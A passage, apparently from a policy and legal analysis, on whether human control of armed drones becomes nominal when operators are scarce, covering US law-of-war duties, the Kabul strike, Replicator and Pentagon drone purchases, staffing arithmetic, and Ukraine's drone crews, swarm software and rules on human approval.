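Defenders of the floor can reasonably reply that a weapons review is only a preliminary check, and that the law of war binds whoever uses the weapon afterwards. According to the ICRC's *Frequently asked questions*, that law applies to all means and methods of warfare. It has no exception for forces that cannot afford enough operators.

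Article 57 of the Protocol requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to take all feasible precautions to limit harm to civilians. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The United States accepts a duty to take feasible precautions even though it has not joined the Protocol.

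The duty depends largely on what is "feasible", which states usually define as what is practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Staffing looks like one of those circumstances, so on this reading a smaller crew has a lesser duty. If an operator has 42 seconds, a check that takes 90 is not practically possible. Courts have also long judged soldiers by what they could reasonably know at the time. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of one charge, the devastation of northern Norway, because the situation as it appeared to him could justify his decision, even though he was mistaken.

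That reading leaves out the people who created the circumstances. Article 57 applies to those who plan attacks, and a commander who assigns 20 drones to one operator is planning how the attacks will happen. Using fewer drones was practicable when the commander made that choice. In 2000, a committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal took a similar approach in its review of NATO's bombing campaign, writing that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating information about targets. A system is unlikely to be effective if its operator has no time to evaluate that information.

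Not attacking is also always feasible. In the example, an operator who stays below 70 percent utilisation can properly check nine requests in 20 minutes. If the operator leaves the other 11 unapproved, the force obeys the law but gets little more from its 20 drones than it would from nine. This is the strongest argument that the law sets a floor, because obeying it removes most of the military benefit of overloading operators.

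It works only if operators let the 11 targets go. They will be under pressure not to, particularly if their own side is losing soldiers, and a 42-second check will seem good enough when the software is usually right. The law does not specify how long verification must take. A force that keeps no record of the time spent on each decision can believe in good faith that its operators are taking every feasible precaution.

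### What a commander must know to be liable

Even if understaffing breaches the duty to take precautions, it is much harder to hold an individual criminally responsible for it. Under Article 86 of the Protocol, superiors are responsible for a subordinate's breach if they did not take all feasible measures in their power to stop it when they knew, or had information that should have enabled them to conclude, that it was happening or about to happen. The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, goes further and covers military commanders who "should have known" of their forces' crimes. The United States has joined neither treaty.

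The main obstacle to holding a commander responsible for failing to prevent an overloaded operator's mistake is that the operator must first have committed a crime. The Rome Statute's crime of attacking civilians requires intent. An operator who mistakes a family for fighters because 19 other drones also need attention did not intend to attack civilians, and so did not commit that crime.

The Yugoslavia tribunal was less demanding about intent. In the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, it accepted that recklessness could be enough. Suppose a commander sees test results showing that operators with 20 drones miss a third of the bad targets, and assigns 20 anyway. A prosecutor could at least try to call that reckless. A commander who never ordered the test would be harder to convict, which gives commanders a reason not to order it.

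The military can discipline people for conduct that is not a war crime. Dereliction of duty is an offense under American law even when it results from negligence, and senior officers can reprimand or remove a commander without a trial, as Navy leaders did after two fatal collisions in 2017. These milder penalties are the more realistic deterrent, but they depend on senior officers who may have approved the staffing themselves.

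### The Kabul strike of August 2021

On 29 August 2021, an American drone fired a missile at a Toyota in a Kabul courtyard, killing ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber at Kabul airport had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans, and the military believed that Ahmadi was preparing another attack. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at first called the strike "righteous", but the Pentagon admitted on 17 September that it had been a mistake.

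Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and found no violation of law, including the law of war. He blamed errors in execution, poor communication and confirmation bias, meaning the team interpreted what it saw to fit what it already believed. A child was visible on the video about two minutes before the launch, but Said thought only someone looking for a child would have noticed. In December 2021, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted two senior commanders' recommendations, which did not include punishing anyone. The head of Ahmadi's organisation objected strongly.

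A lack of operators does not explain this strike. The military had followed one car for about eight hours, which nobody supervising 20 drones could do. Kabul is therefore a good test of whether commanders can expect to face consequences for mistakes, but not of whether cost erodes supervision.

The result is discouraging for advocates of floors. In Kabul, a team watched a single car for most of a day and still killed ten civilians, and nobody received even a reprimand. A commander whose operator had 42 seconds could reasonably expect leniency too. The more overloaded an operator was, the easier it is to excuse the operator's honest mistake. To hold the commander accountable, investigators would have to treat the overload as the commander's own failure, and the Kabul decision gives commanders little reason to expect that.

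In the Uruzgan case, by contrast, McChrystal's reprimands reached senior leaders. With one case on each side, accountability looks real but unpredictable, so the risk of a penalty gives a commander little reason to turn down extra drones.

There is a reasonable argument for the Pentagon's decision. People who fear punishment hide their mistakes, and if the whole process failed, disciplining one officer might have changed very little. A more useful remedy, which Said recommended, is to have someone challenge the team's assumptions before a strike. But that takes another trained person, whose job looks unproductive whenever the team is right, so a force short of people would be tempted to leave the post vacant.

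### The supply of military lawyers

Reviews and legal advice depend on judge advocates, the services' uniformed lawyers. Article 82 of the Protocol requires legal advisers to be available to military commanders, and McKee and Colclough note that the United States has not expressed dissent from it. Pentagon policy calls for qualified advisers at all levels of command but, as with operators, does not specify how many.

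In February 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force and sought new nominees for those posts and the Navy's. He was not trying to save money; he said he did not want lawyers who would act as roadblocks to the president's orders. These officers head the legal offices that carry out most weapons reviews in their services. Replacing them leaves the number of reviewers almost unchanged, but it may make reviewers more worried about the consequences of objecting to a weapon.

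In September 2025 the Pentagon also approved a plan to lend the Justice Department up to 600 of its lawyers as temporary immigration judges. *Senate advances effort to investigate use of JAG officers as immigration judges* (Ioanes, 2026) puts the number used at roughly 600, including those working for federal prosecutors as special assistant US attorneys. Two weeks earlier, *GOP lawmakers axe provision to limit the use of JAGs in civilian roles* (Novelly, 2026) had put it at only "dozens". This large gap may exist because the higher figure reflects how many the Pentagon authorised or includes lawyers who had already returned.

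Congress has not stopped the practice. Novelly reports that Republican lawmakers removed a provision that would have limited it, and the Senate measure that Ioanes describes would require only an investigation. Some of the lawyers are reservists who did not volunteer. Turley and Ewers (2026) argue in *Why It’s Wrong to Involuntarily Mobilize Reserve JAGs for Immigration Cases* that federal law allows involuntary mobilisation only to provide forces for war or national emergencies.

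One reservist's case bears on military lawyers' independence as well as their numbers. *Military lawyer swiftly fired after defying Trump deportation push* (Goodman, 2025) reports that an Army Reserve lawyer was fired as an immigration judge after granting asylum at a high rate. Immigration courts belong to the Justice Department, so the case is weak evidence of how the Pentagon treats lawyers who object to weapons or strikes.

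The effect on the use of force is unknown. No public report links these transfers to a late weapons review or to a strike that went ahead without legal advice, and many of the lawyers may have been working on courts martial or contracts beforehand. But if the Army adopted McKee and Colclough's proposal to move initial reviews to lawyers in the field, it would need more of them there, and the Pentagon lent lawyers to the immigration courts despite the requirement to keep advisers available.

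## Replicator and US plans for very large numbers of cheap drones

Neither the Pentagon's directive nor a legal weapons review stops a military from buying more armed drones than it has people to supervise. The United States has been planning very large purchases since 2023. Officials have published quantities, prices and delivery dates, but have said very little about how many people will operate the drones.

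### What Replicator promised and delivered

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, announced Replicator, an initiative to field thousands of attritable drones within 18 to 24 months. Attritable drones are cheap enough that their owner accepts losing them in combat. Hicks wanted to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), the Pentagon selected systems including two small attack drones, the Switchblade 600 and the Altius-600, as well as reconnaissance drones and uncrewed vessels. It also picked seven companies to write the autonomy and command-and-control software that one person would need to direct several vehicles.

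A year later, the Department of Defense's *DOD Innovation Fact Sheet* (2024) still described Replicator as on track to deliver "multiple thousands" of systems by August 2025. Two months before that deadline, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Congress of "enormous strides", as Responsible Statecraft noted. T. S. Allen, who had led the first phase, said at a public event that Replicator had delivered hundreds of systems by the deadline and had thousands more on contract, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD touts 'successful transition' for Replicator initiative* (2025).

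The plan also left open who would operate the drones. In January 2026 the Congressional Research Service still listed as issues for Congress how many people thousands of uncrewed systems would need, how to train those people, and which other jobs would lose people as a result. A classified answer may exist, since the Pentagon kept most of Replicator secret. But some members of Congress also found it hard to get information, and the Pentagon could put off the question because only hundreds of drones had been delivered.

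### Purchases in the hundreds of thousands

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which the Pentagon set up in 2025, has since absorbed Replicator. The group concentrates on larger one-way attack drones and small uncrewed boats, while a programme called Drone Dominance buys very small drones for ground troops.

Travis Metz, who was managing Drone Dominance, described the programme's plans at a hearing in March 2026 (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the American Small Drone Industrial Base*, 2026). It had $1.1 billion to spend over 18 months. It would first order 30,000 one-way attack drones at $5,000 each, then another 50,000 or 60,000 in a round starting in August, and aimed to get the price below $2,000. The committee's chairman expected 300,000 drones by 2027. In October, Hegseth spoke of hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems this year and millions in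 the years after (Oliverio, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, 2026).

The plans for training were much vaguer. Owen West, the programme's senior adviser, told the senators that deliveries on this scale would "require the services to establish training hubs". The first drones were due that same month, so some units would receive them before the hubs existed. In the programme's trials, experienced operators had received two hours of training on each drone. Metz mentioned this to show that the drones were easy to use, not as a standard for new pilots.

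Senator Jack Reed asked how the Pentagon would control large numbers of autonomous systems, which he thought made miscalculation more likely. Metz, who had 28 seconds left to answer, replied that operators "are on the loop on this 100 percent of the time" and that Pentagon lawyers were involved at every step. His answer does not rule out nominal supervision, because an operator can be on the loop for fifty drones at once. Metz had just said that companies in the second round would have to start reducing pilots' mental load, so that a pilot need not fly the drone at every moment. That could improve supervision, or it could let each pilot control more drones.

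The soldiers and marines who tested the drones scored them on ease of use and lethality. Both criteria are reasonable, but neither measures whether a pilot would notice that the drone was heading for the wrong target.

### New commands and new jobs

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, which is meant to bring the military's drone efforts under one four-star officer by October 2027. In the same speech, he promised new job specialties in every military department (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The 30 November memo that Vincent obtained set the deadline for guidance on those career fields and gave the project's leaders until 7 January to nominate a commander. According to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation. Vincent's account of the memo gives no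 number of operators or training places.

Much of the reorganisation is about buying drones. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that in July Hegseth ordered the creation of a single manager for the Pentagon's unmanned systems. *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that the Army ordered the creation of its own autonomous systems command on 1 October and told its acquisition chief to put one office in charge of buying the systems it considers most important.

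The services have also started to create specialist jobs, but in small numbers. The Navy introduced a robotics specialty for sailors in February 2024 and said its first intake would be "small and selective" (Correll (2024), in *Navy introduces new robotics warfare rating*). The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Army Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems Programs* (May 2026) found no sign that the Army had a professional specialty for ground soldiers who operate small drones. It also cited a 2025 study by RAND, a research organisation that often works for the Pentagon, which concluded that the Army could not train enough operators.

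On 2 October 2026, ten warrant officers became the Army's first robotics technicians after a 19-week course. They will mostly advise senior commanders on how to use robots (Lawrence, 2026, *Army Special Forces graduate first batch of Robotics Technician Integrators*). The day before, the acting Army secretary had ordered posts for these technicians and for drone specialists in "all applicable Army units" (Slayton, 2026, *Hundreds of soldiers transfer to newly created jobs in robotics and space*). This order is the closest thing to a published personnel plan, but the reports on it do not give the number of posts.

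A force can also have plenty of drone operators without creating a separate career for them. The Biden administration opposed a separate Drone Corps in the Army, saying it would cause too much specialisation. If every infantry soldier learns to fly a small drone, much as they learn to use a radio, the Army may not need many specialists for short attack flights. But supervising several drones for eight hours while they search for targets is closer to a full-time job.

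### Operators for 10,000 drones

Suppose a force owns 10,000 drones that search for targets. It keeps a tenth of them in use at any time and runs three eight-hour shifts a day. With one drone per operator, it needs 1,000 operators on duty and 3,000 over the day. With five drones per operator, it needs 600 over the day, and with twenty it needs 150.

Three people cannot keep a post filled all year, because they need days off, leave and training. The last two columns of the table therefore use the earlier assumptions of five people per post at $150,000 a year each.

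| Vehicles per operator | Operators on duty | Operators over three shifts | Operators at five per post | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 | $750 million |
| 5 | 200 | 600 | 1,000 | $150 million |
| 20 | 50 | 150 | 250 | $37.5 million |

These figures leave out mechanics, launch crews and video analysts. They are also low by Air Force standards. The Air Force's minimum of ten crews per Reaper patrol would require 10,000 pilots for 1,000 aircraft in the air.

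The only published number to compare with these is the ten robotics technicians, who have a different job. Even if each operator controlled twenty vehicles, the 150 operators needed would be fifteen times as many. The Army has other drone operators, so this does not measure the real gap. But nobody outside the Pentagon can work out which row of the table the Pentagon is planning for.

A shortage of training places could limit the number of operators before salaries do. A school with 100 places and a four-week course could train 1,200 people in a 48-week year. It would need two and a half years to produce 3,000 operators, about half a year to produce 600 and eight weeks to produce 150. A force that needed its drones in the air within six months would therefore have a strong reason to choose at least five vehicles per operator, however much money it had.

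The result also depends heavily on the assumption that only a tenth of the drones are in use. Suppose the force hires 600 operators to work in three shifts, so that each operator on duty controls five drones under that assumption. If a war starts and the commander launches half the fleet, the 200 operators on duty would have 5,000 drones, or 25 each. Calling in all three shifts at once would reduce this to about eight each, but the operators couldn't keep that up for long. The commander could launch fewer drones, much as the Pentagon cut its Predator and Reaper patrols in 2015. That would be harder to accept in a war with China, since the Pentagon is buying cheap drones in bulk so that it can use many of them together.

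### One-way weapons and searching drones

Most of the drones on order are small one-way attack drones, to which this arithmetic does not apply. The pilot of a first-person-view drone watches through its camera and steers it into the target. Each drone normally needs its own pilot, but only for a short flight.

If each of 300,000 such drones took half an hour of a pilot's time, including preparation, they would take 150,000 hours in total. If five people share a post that is staffed around the clock, each works about 1,750 hours a year, so 86 people could in theory fly all 300,000 drones within a year. A real force would need far more pilots, because attacks come in bursts and pilots have to be with the units that need them. Still, keeping 1,000 searching drones in the air all year, with one operator per drone, would take 8.76 million hours, 58 times as many. The millions of one-way drones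 that Hegseth forecasts would therefore need much less supervision than their number suggests.

With other one-way weapons, people must exercise judgment before launch. American forces first used the LUCAS, a copy of Iran's Shahed-136, in combat shortly before the March hearing. If a drone like this flies to coordinates that people chose beforehand, they have little to supervise during the flight, so understaffing would matter most among those who choose and check the coordinates.

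One-way drones differ in how much supervision they need. The Army wants one with a range of up to 20 kilometres that can track, monitor and attack ground targets. A weapon like this, often called a loitering munition, may circle for some time before there is anything to attack, and someone has to supervise it throughout. A list of purchases would be more informative if it separated drones that fly straight to a known target from those that search for one.

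Large purchases could also help with the shortage of operators. Metz expected the forces to use up most of the small drones in training, and thought proper training would take hundreds of thousands a year. If each new pilot used 20, an illustrative figure, 300,000 drones would train 15,000 pilots. A force that practises on this scale will have far more people who can fly a drone than one that keeps its drones in storage.

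### Drones that fly with fighters

The Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft are uncrewed jets that will accompany crewed fighters. In March 2023, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall gave a planning figure of 1,000 of them, based on two for each of 200 future fighters and two for each of 300 F-35s. This implies two uncrewed jets per operator if the fighter's pilot supervises both.

Two drones per fighter is low compared with the simulator experiments, but the people in those experiments did not also have to fly a fighter. The ratio is also an average for the whole fleet, so it could be higher on a particular mission. If half the fighters were under repair and all the drones were ready, sending every drone would leave each pilot with four. Kendall offered the ratio as a basis for planning, not as a limit on how many drones a commander could assign to each pilot.

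### What the 2027 budget does to the claim that money is short

The Pentagon requested $1.5 trillion for 2027, 42 percent more than in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). About $75 billion would go to drones and defences against them. The request for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group rose from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion. In its budget announcement, the Department of Defense promised growth that would "provide the manpower we need" for new capabilities.

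Oliverio gives a breakdown of $53.6 billion of this money:

- $16.9 billion to buy uncrewed systems
- $14.4 billion for defences against drones
- $13.5 billion for supplying forces under attack
- $4.5 billion for software that lets drones work together
- $4.3 billion for "institutional systems and personnel"

Ars Technica's *Pentagon wants $54B for drones, more than most nations' military budgets* (2026) reports that the request also covers training drone operators, but the breakdown does not show how much of the last item would pay for them. A tenth of that item would cover about 2,900 operators for a year. Even the most generous staffing in the table, 5,000 people for 10,000 drones, would cost 1.4 percent of the $53.6 billion each year. The United States can afford to supervise a fleet of this size properly, so the simplest version of the cost argument does not fit American plans for 2027.

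The funding is better suited to buying drones than to hiring people, though. All but $1 billion of the group's request depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) warned in April that the increase might last only one year, since another such bill would be unlikely if Democrats won a chamber of Congress. They won the midterm elections in November, so passing one will be much harder once the new Congress meets in January. Hegseth was still asking for about $50 billion in October and called it a one-time investment, though it is unclear whether this was the same money.

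A force pays for a drone once but pays an operator every year, and new career fields need funding for decades. An official with a large sum to spend over the next few years, and no promise of more, could sensibly buy 10,000 drones but hesitate to create 5,000 permanent posts. Task & Purpose reports that the Pentagon would have up to five years to spend the money, which would help start training schools but not sustain them afterwards.

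The Senate Appropriations Committee has made a similar complaint about the whole defence budget. Its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $1.07 trillion, which it calls the largest annual discretionary sum for defence in American history after inflation. The committee wants steady yearly increases for drones and other priorities, and argues that "one-time infusions of cash alone" will not achieve the necessary progress. It was mostly worried about weapons production, but the argument applies more strongly to salaries.

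Cost can influence staffing even when the budget is generous. At $5,000 each, 10,000 small attack drones cost $50 million, about what 333 operators cost for a year. Drones that can search for hours cost more, but as their price falls, operators will make up a growing share of the total, and cutting their number will become a more obvious way to save money.

### The case for one operator with many vehicles

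The military case rests more on the limited supply of operators than on saving salaries. *One Operator, Many Platforms*, a 2026 commentary by Richard Drake for the British defence institute RUSI, argues that human attention limits how many cheap drones a force can use. Most such drones need at least one operator each. Training an operator takes three or four weeks, and NATO countries cannot assume they will have enough people or training places for thousands of drones.

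Operators also need repeated training. Drake cites earlier research which found that drones need new software, sensors or radios every six to 12 weeks because the enemy learns to counter them. Each update may require operators to learn something new, and a force with 3,000 operators would then have to retrain far more people than one with 600.

In Drake's proposal, the operator sets goals and limits, such as searching one area or investigating one vehicle, and software handles the routine flying. The operator still authorises attacks. Smaller teams can work from protected positions and send out fewer radio signals that an enemy could use to find them. For a force under fire, this may be a better reason than saving money to station fewer operators near the front.

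A group of drones can also cooperate in ways that are hard to arrange when each has its own pilot. Drake describes a group in which one drone finds a target, another confirms it, a third strikes and a fourth jams the enemy or acts as a decoy. The operator then makes one decision about four vehicles. If each request came from a group of four, the operator in the earlier example could supervise 36 drones instead of nine without making more decisions.

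This works only if the operator has enough information to judge each attack, and most of that information comes from the group of drones. If the drone that confirms targets uses the same recognition software as the drone that finds them, both may make the same mistake, and the operator will see two matching identifications. Drake also wants buyers to consider operator workload when they choose systems. Metz did not mention workload when he listed what the American testers had scored.

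### How purchase targets could lead to thin supervision

Critics can accept all these advantages and still object to the order in which the Pentagon is making decisions. It set targets for drones first, and the services are still working out the operators' jobs and training schools. If that continues, the number of drones per operator will be the number commanders want to use divided by the number of operators available. A ratio of 25 to one could then result from separate decisions about purchases and staffing, without anyone having decided that it was safe.

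American policy would probably allow this, since its standard of human judgment does not require a human in the loop (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Once a force has organised its units and war plans around one operator for every twenty drones, going back to one for every five would require four times as many operators. The force might not have the capacity to train them, even if tests showed that operators were failing to notice bad attacks.

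Purchase targets do not make nominal human control inevitable. A force can keep drones in storage, use them mainly against targets that people have already checked, or limit the number searching for targets at once to what its operators can handle. The first large American orders are for drones that one pilot flies at a time, so they create little immediate pressure to assign more drones to each operator. The danger is greater with the loitering weapons and larger drones that the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group is developing, about which much less is public.

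The guidance on career fields is a good opportunity to prevent the problem. The Pentagon could require anyone buying searching drones to state the planned number of vehicles per operator and the number of trained operators this implies. They would then have to choose a row of the table before the drones arrive.

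## Ukraine's drone units under a shortage of soldiers

Ukraine has had to work out who will operate its cheap drones while fighting a war with too few soldiers, a question the United States is still working through. Ukraine will produce seven million drones in 2026, according to a training study by LSE IDEAS (2026), and Livingstone (2026) reports in *‘We don’t have infantry’* that machines increasingly hold its front line. If a shortage of people makes human control nominal, it should have happened in Ukraine first. But each small attack drone there still usually needs more than one person, and some labour-saving measures leave the decision to the pilot.

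### Three people for one drone

The typical small attack drone in Ukraine is the first-person-view (FPV) drone. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, Jajcay (2025) describes six months on an FPV team in the Donbas. The drones had no compass or satellite navigation, so a navigator told the pilot where to fly. The navigator could usually see the drone's video and the pictures from other aircraft tracking the target. An analyst at the drone maker RSI Europe considers the navigator the team's central figure, because the pilot does not have to follow the wider situation.

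A standard crew size is hard to find. Georgetown University's research centre CSET describes each FPV drone as having one pilot and a small support team. A Ukrainian officer cited by the newsletter Ukraine's Arms Monitor said a mission normally flown with three drones would take nine people without special software, which suggests about three people per drone.

The navigator gives the crew a second observer and more information about the target than the pilot has. But the job exists mainly because the drone cannot navigate by itself. If better software takes over navigation, a unit short of soldiers could drop the navigator without noticing that it had also lost a check on the pilot.

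In Jajcay's records, only 43 percent of sorties hit the intended target, and enemy jamming brought down 31 percent. A sortie took about 15 minutes from request to strike in good conditions. With three people per drone, each hit therefore took about 1.7 person-hours, not counting preparation or waiting. If the jammed sorties had succeeded as often as the others, each hit would have taken 1.2 person-hours, a saving almost as large as that from removing one of the three people.

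Ukraine also has many pilots. Kyiv Post's *So Where Does Ukraine Get So Many 'Ace' Drone Pilots From?* estimates that 25,000 to 40,000 people actively fly drones in combat. If they shared seven million drones a year equally, each would fly 15 to 23 a month, or four to six hours at 15 minutes per drone. This is a crude average, since many pilots fly reusable drones, but flying time does not seem to be the main constraint. Pilots have to wait in position along a long front for targets, better weather or a free radio frequency. Jajcay's team could wait half an hour for a frequency. Giving an FPV pilot two drones at once would not shorten those waits.

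### Jamming and the last seconds of flight

Automatic guidance in the last stretch of flight is a response to jamming. The pilot chooses a target and locks the drone onto it, and software steers the rest of the way if the radio link fails. The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) points out that human input often ends at lock-on, hundreds of metres from impact. At 60 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 300 metres in 18 seconds. If the link has failed, nobody can call off the attack in that time, even if a civilian walks into view.

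Pilots already had little control at this stage. Drones often lost their radio link near the ground, and Jajcay describes pilots who made the drone climb, pointed it at the target and relied on inertia to carry it there. They could not call off those attacks either. Automatic guidance increases the distance a drone flies after the pilot can no longer call off the attack, and it allows attacks that jamming would have prevented.

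Guidance modules do not remove anyone from the crew. In Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers*, Maksym Savanevskyi, whose company The Fourth Law sells the modules, says they make a radio-controlled drone two to four times as effective. If "effective" means the share of sorties that hit, a fourfold improvement is possible only from a hit rate of 25 percent or lower, well below Jajcay's 43 percent. A smaller gain is plausible given how many drones Jajcay's team lost to jamming.

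Fibre-optic drones resist jamming while keeping the pilot in control. The drone trails a thin cable that carries the video and the pilot's commands, so unless the cable breaks, the pilot can turn the drone away until the moment of impact. These drones now make up 70 percent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, an interview study for the Australian Army, reports that they typically had a range of 15 to 25 kilometres in January 2026 and that some now reportedly reach 40 to 50. The cable is heavy and can snag on trees.

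The Lieber Institute article calls the requirement for a human to approve every attack "effectively dead" in Ukraine, partly because of jamming. It makes an exception for fibre-optic drones, but that exception is large, since they make up 70 percent of the National Guard's drones. The Guard presumably chose cables to hit more targets, not to improve supervision, but its choice shows that jamming does not always force an army to give up control.

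### One pilot for five bombers

The case for giving each operator more vehicles is stronger for heavy bomber drones. Their targets can be 35 to 60 kilometres from the launch site, more than 25 minutes' flight each way. A mass raid used to need a pilot for every drone. The drone unit Lasar's Group now uses route-planning software to assign up to five bombers to one pilot, who connects to each for a few minutes to line up the strike. Euromaidan Press attributes the change to the shortage of people.

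If each strike takes four minutes of the pilot's time and the flight there and back takes 50, a pilot handling five bombers is busy for 20 minutes of each 54-minute cycle. That is 37 percent of the time, well below the 70 percent limit from the simulator studies. The pilot still lines up every strike and can call it off. Ukraine can therefore use one pilot instead of five without reducing the attention each target gets, but only if the bombers arrive one after another.

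A similar system already delivers supplies. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes an operator who marks an area on a map, lets the software plan routes for a group of drones, and takes manual control only in the final minutes. The ministry credits the system with doubling one battalion's deliveries within a month. Dropping food in the wrong place is much less serious than bombing the wrong building, so the delivery results do not show how many armed drones the operator could handle.

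Reconnaissance carries a different risk, because a person watching several drones' cameras may miss the civilians in one of them, and an attack crew elsewhere may then rely on that person's report. Sine Engineering sells modules that let one pilot run several small drones by flying each to its observation point and back, so that the pilot only turns the cameras. The company's chief executive told the Ukrainian outlet Oboronka that 70 to 80 percent of the current need for autonomy is in reconnaissance.

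### Swarm software in combat

The Ukrainian company Swarmer makes software that lets a small team direct several drones as a group. The officer who gave the figure of nine people said three are enough with the software: a planner, a navigator and an operator. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025) reports that the officer's unit had used it more than 100 times by September 2025, usually with three drones, and that other units had used it with up to eight. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Uses Autonomous Drone Swarm Against Russian Forces* describes a standard group of one reconnaissance drone and two bombers attacking a Russian trench.

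On these figures, the crew falls from three people per drone to one. If the same three-person team ran eight drones, it would have fewer than one person for every two drones, and only one of the three is the operator.

Accounts differ on who decides to attack. In Mind.ua's *Lords of the Swarm*, Swarmer's founders say that a human makes the final decision to strike. The Decoder, citing a Wall Street Journal report, reports that a person marks the area to attack and the drones then decide which of them will strike and when, without ongoing human intervention. Both accounts could be true if the human decides to attack whatever is in a particular trench. That decision may be carefully considered if people have already studied the target, but it is a weaker safeguard if the area is large or the enemy has left. It is also unclear whether the operator can reliably stop the drones once they have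 started to coordinate the attack.

Human control is at greater risk of becoming nominal when software proposes targets than when the pilot of an ordinary FPV drone finds the target and steers the drone into it by hand. The Cipher Brief warns of "rubber-stamping" as software recommends more targets at greater speed, although it also finds that full autonomy is rare in Ukraine.

Sources disagree about how widely swarms are used. Serhii Kupriienko, Swarmer's founder, told Defense One that soldiers had conducted more than 70,000 operations with the company's software. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* finds that forces have not used swarms on any meaningful scale in Ukraine. Kupriienko's total may include flights in which the software did something simpler than coordinate an attack. Swarms have not yet changed the typical crew. Even if each of the officer's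 100 missions used eight drones, the total would be 800, while Ukraine used more than 200,000 drones a month on average in 2025, by Molloy's account.

### Pilots far from the front

Remote piloting protects the people Ukraine finds hardest to replace. In *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, Watling (2025) reports that Russian forces systematically locate and attack drone pilots to push them back from the front. Molloy's study likewise calls the operator "Target #1". For *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea's highways*, Farrell (2026) watched a crew in southern Ukraine assemble and launch car-sized attack drones, which pilots elsewhere in the country then flew by satellite link.

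Each sortie still needs a launch crew and a pilot, so the saving in people comes from sharing pilots between launch sites. Suppose five sites each need a pilot 20 percent of the time, independently of one another. The unit needs five pilots if they have to stay on site, but if they can work from anywhere, two can meet the demand about 94 percent of the time, with each flying only one drone at a time. The pilot chooses or confirms the target and can turn the drone away as long as the link holds.

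Staffing is harder for drones that shoot down other drones, because Russia attacks in waves and many sites need a pilot at the same moment. Ukraine first confirmed a remotely flown interception on 24 March 2026, and Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov announced the following month that it was expanding the technology. One soldier in Molloy's study described a radar crew and a flying crew working together to find each target, so interception has remained labour-intensive too.

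Manufacturers want to automate interception. The Fourth Law sells a module that marks an incoming Shahed, a Russian long-range attack drone, so that the pilot knows where to fly. Savanevskyi predicted in August that Ukrainian companies would field fully automatic versions by the end of the year. According to Small Wars Journal, a planned battery of 64 interceptors would need a human only at the last step. A person can still stop the attack if that step is a real check, but the check could become nominal if dozens of targets arrive together. The harm is likely to be smaller than in other attacks because the target has nobody on board, although a mistake could bring down a friendly aircraft.

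Automation does not always reduce the number of people needed. Yevhen Lesin, of a Ukrainian brigade that specialises in interception, told Oboronka that launching drones automatically from ground robots creates technical problems and requires more people.

### The rule on human approval

Accounts of Ukraine's rules on autonomous weapons conflict. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* reports that the Ministry of Defence prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires humans to verify targets in the final stages of interception, but also that Ukraine has no official policy or framework on deploying autonomous weapons that use AI. An interviewee in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* says that no regulation limits military AI. The ministry's prohibition may be an internal instruction rather than a public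 policy, which would explain part of the disagreement.

The most detailed text is Geneva Call's *The Use of Unmanned Systems in Armed Conflicts* (2026), a set of guidelines. Two of its four authors are legal officers from Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, the separate branch for drone warfare. Under the guidelines, autonomous drones must remain under "meaningful human control" both when someone selects the target and at the moment of attack. The American standard does not require control at the moment of attack. But the guidelines are recommendations, and they do not set a crew size or a maximum number of drones per operator.

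They also contain a waiver. A checklist bars a launch until the crew has confirmed every point, including that the operator keeps the final decision, "or a superior commander's authorisation is obtained". Read literally, this wording could let a commander who is short of operators excuse the crew from the requirement for human control. The waiver may be intended only for unconfirmed details, such as a second source on the target, but the checklist does not limit it to those.

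Another gap in the guidelines concerns last-stage guidance, which lets a drone carry on towards a locked target after it loses communication. The guidelines recommend that an autonomous drone in this situation switch to a safe mode, such as returning to base. The recommendation probably doesn't apply to last-stage guidance, because the guidelines define an autonomous drone as one that finds and selects targets by itself, and here a pilot selects the target.

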